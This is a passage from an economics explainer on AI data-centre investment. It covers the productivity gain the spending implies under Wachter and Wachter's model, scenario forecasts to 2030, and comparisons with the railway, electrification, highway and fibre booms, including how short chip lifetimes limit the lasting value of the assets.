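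Thoelcke reports that Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said in November that spending on data centres up to 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion the firm had projected. This is one investor's opinion, and the largest companies were still raising their spending plans in October. At Cahn's 50 percent margin, cutting spending from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion would reduce the revenue needed from $14 trillion to $7 trillion. Chip sellers would lose sales, and companies that already own chips would face less competition.

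### What productivity gain would justify the spending

In a working paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in June 2026, Wachter and Wachter take the spending as given and calculate that AI companies must become about 2.7 times more productive for it to break even.

The model uses companies' equipment purchases to infer what managers believe about productivity growth. A company that wants to maximise profit keeps adding equipment until the last dollar spent only just earns its required return. In the model, the best amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so a company that becomes twice as productive wants twice as much equipment. The growth in equipment therefore indicates how much productivity growth would make the purchases worthwhile.

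The calculation has three steps.

1. The five largest companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year and that this spending only replaced it, so the companies owned $620 billion of equipment.
2. From 2024 to 2027, the companies will spend $2,452 billion, including a forecast for 2026 and an estimate for 2027.
3. If m is the productivity multiple, the spending must replace one year's wear on the old equipment, expand the total from $620 billion to m times that amount, and replace three years' wear on the larger total.

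2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m]

Solving this gives m = 2.69. The $2,452 billion then consists of $155 billion for the first year's replacement, about $1,050 billion for expansion and about $1,250 billion for later replacement.

With the extra equipment in place, the sector's yearly output would also be 2.7 times as large. Wachter and Wachter put it at $870 billion before the boom and $2.34 trillion by the end of 2027. The increase of nearly $1.5 trillion is more than four times October's rate of AI revenue. The two amounts measure different things, because the model's AI sector includes the advertising and ordinary cloud computing that the 2022 spending supported. Still, the comparison suggests that AI sales so far account for only a small part of the gain the spending implies.

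The assumed useful life matters less here than in the dispute over depreciation. Using the same formula, a six-year life lowers the multiple to 2.3 and a three-year life raises it to 3.0. The starting point matters more, since the multiple rises to about 4.4 if only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half continued unchanged. Multiples for individual companies range from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, which started with very little equipment.

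The calculation shows what managers would have to believe for their spending to make sense. It is not evidence that productivity has risen, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers could be wrong. The companies could be caught in a bubble, like the firms that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They could also be overbuilding because the market shares they each expect to win add up to more than the whole market. The model leaves out construction delays and assumes that the AI companies together are not destroying value, which critics dispute.

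The paper's forecasts for the years after 2027 also depend on an assumed 50 percent chance of a further jump in productivity in each of 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter have not measured this probability, and choose 50 percent because it represents the greatest uncertainty.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra US output by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $441 billion |
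| One | 50% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

The paper cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Even the lowest figure for output is well above that. But without a further jump, AI investment falls to well under half of its estimated 2027 level. So the spending up to 2027 could prove justified, and chip makers and builders could still face a slump afterwards.

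### Railways, telecoms and chips

Peck reports that AI investment will average 3.6 percent of US output a year, more than any of the country's great construction booms. The figure comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), and an earlier draft gives the averages for the older booms.

| Boom | Years | Average yearly investment, share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
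| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, as projected in March 2026 | 2025–2032 | 2.8% |
| AI, as projected in September 2026 | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The 3.6 percent projection assumes that companies complete 183 gigawatts of US data centres by 2032 and start paying for another 118 gigawatts, at a total cost of $10.3 trillion. EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026) notes that a later version of the paper puts the total at nearly $9 trillion. If companies built only half of what the September draft projects, the average would be 1.8 percent, below the railways' share. Wachter and Wachter put the five largest companies' spending at 2.4 percent of US output in 2026, though some of that money is spent abroad or on things unrelated to AI.

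Apricitas, an economics newsletter, puts current US investment in data centres, computers and software at about 3.5 percent of output. The similarity to 3.6 percent is a coincidence, because the newsletter counts all computers and software, including those unrelated to AI.

The US economy benefited from railways more reliably than their owners did. Track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 in 1916, according to Wachter and Wachter, while output per person nearly tripled. Many railway companies went bankrupt in the financial crises of 1873 and 1893, but trains kept running on their track under new owners. About 63 percent of the network closed, mostly decades later, when cars and motorways took its traffic.

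The telecoms boom ended faster. Companies laid far more fibre than customers needed, and several failed after 2000. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic, went bankrupt in 2002. Its network kept working, and other companies used cheap capacity like this for years as internet traffic grew. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that financial stress often follows such booms when demand disappoints or lenders withdraw, particularly if companies have borrowed heavily.

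Chips would leave behind much less of lasting value than railway track or fibre. Track and fibre stay usable until demand grows, so a buyer who pays a fifth of the original price can still earn money from them 20 years later. Most AI chips will have lost their value by then. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and buildings and power the other third. On that estimate, $1 trillion of spending would leave roughly $330 billion of longer-lasting assets.

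Even the buildings may need new power and cooling systems to house the next generation of chips. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of current AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more and often needs liquid cooling. Grid connections and substations should keep their value better, since new ones take years to obtain.

Short-lived equipment also leaves customers less time to adopt the technology. Electricity supplied 5 percent of the mechanical power used by US industry in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80 percent, according to Bernstein and Cummings. If AI spread that slowly, companies would have to replace their chips about six times before adoption was complete. Early investors would then need either high revenue from the first users or lenders willing to finance each new set.

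Because chips have short lives, a surplus bought in 2026 would mostly disappear by about 2031 if companies stopped replacing them, whereas surplus railway track could hold down freight prices for decades. Prices could then recover, which would help the surviving owners but come too late for whoever had paid for the surplus.
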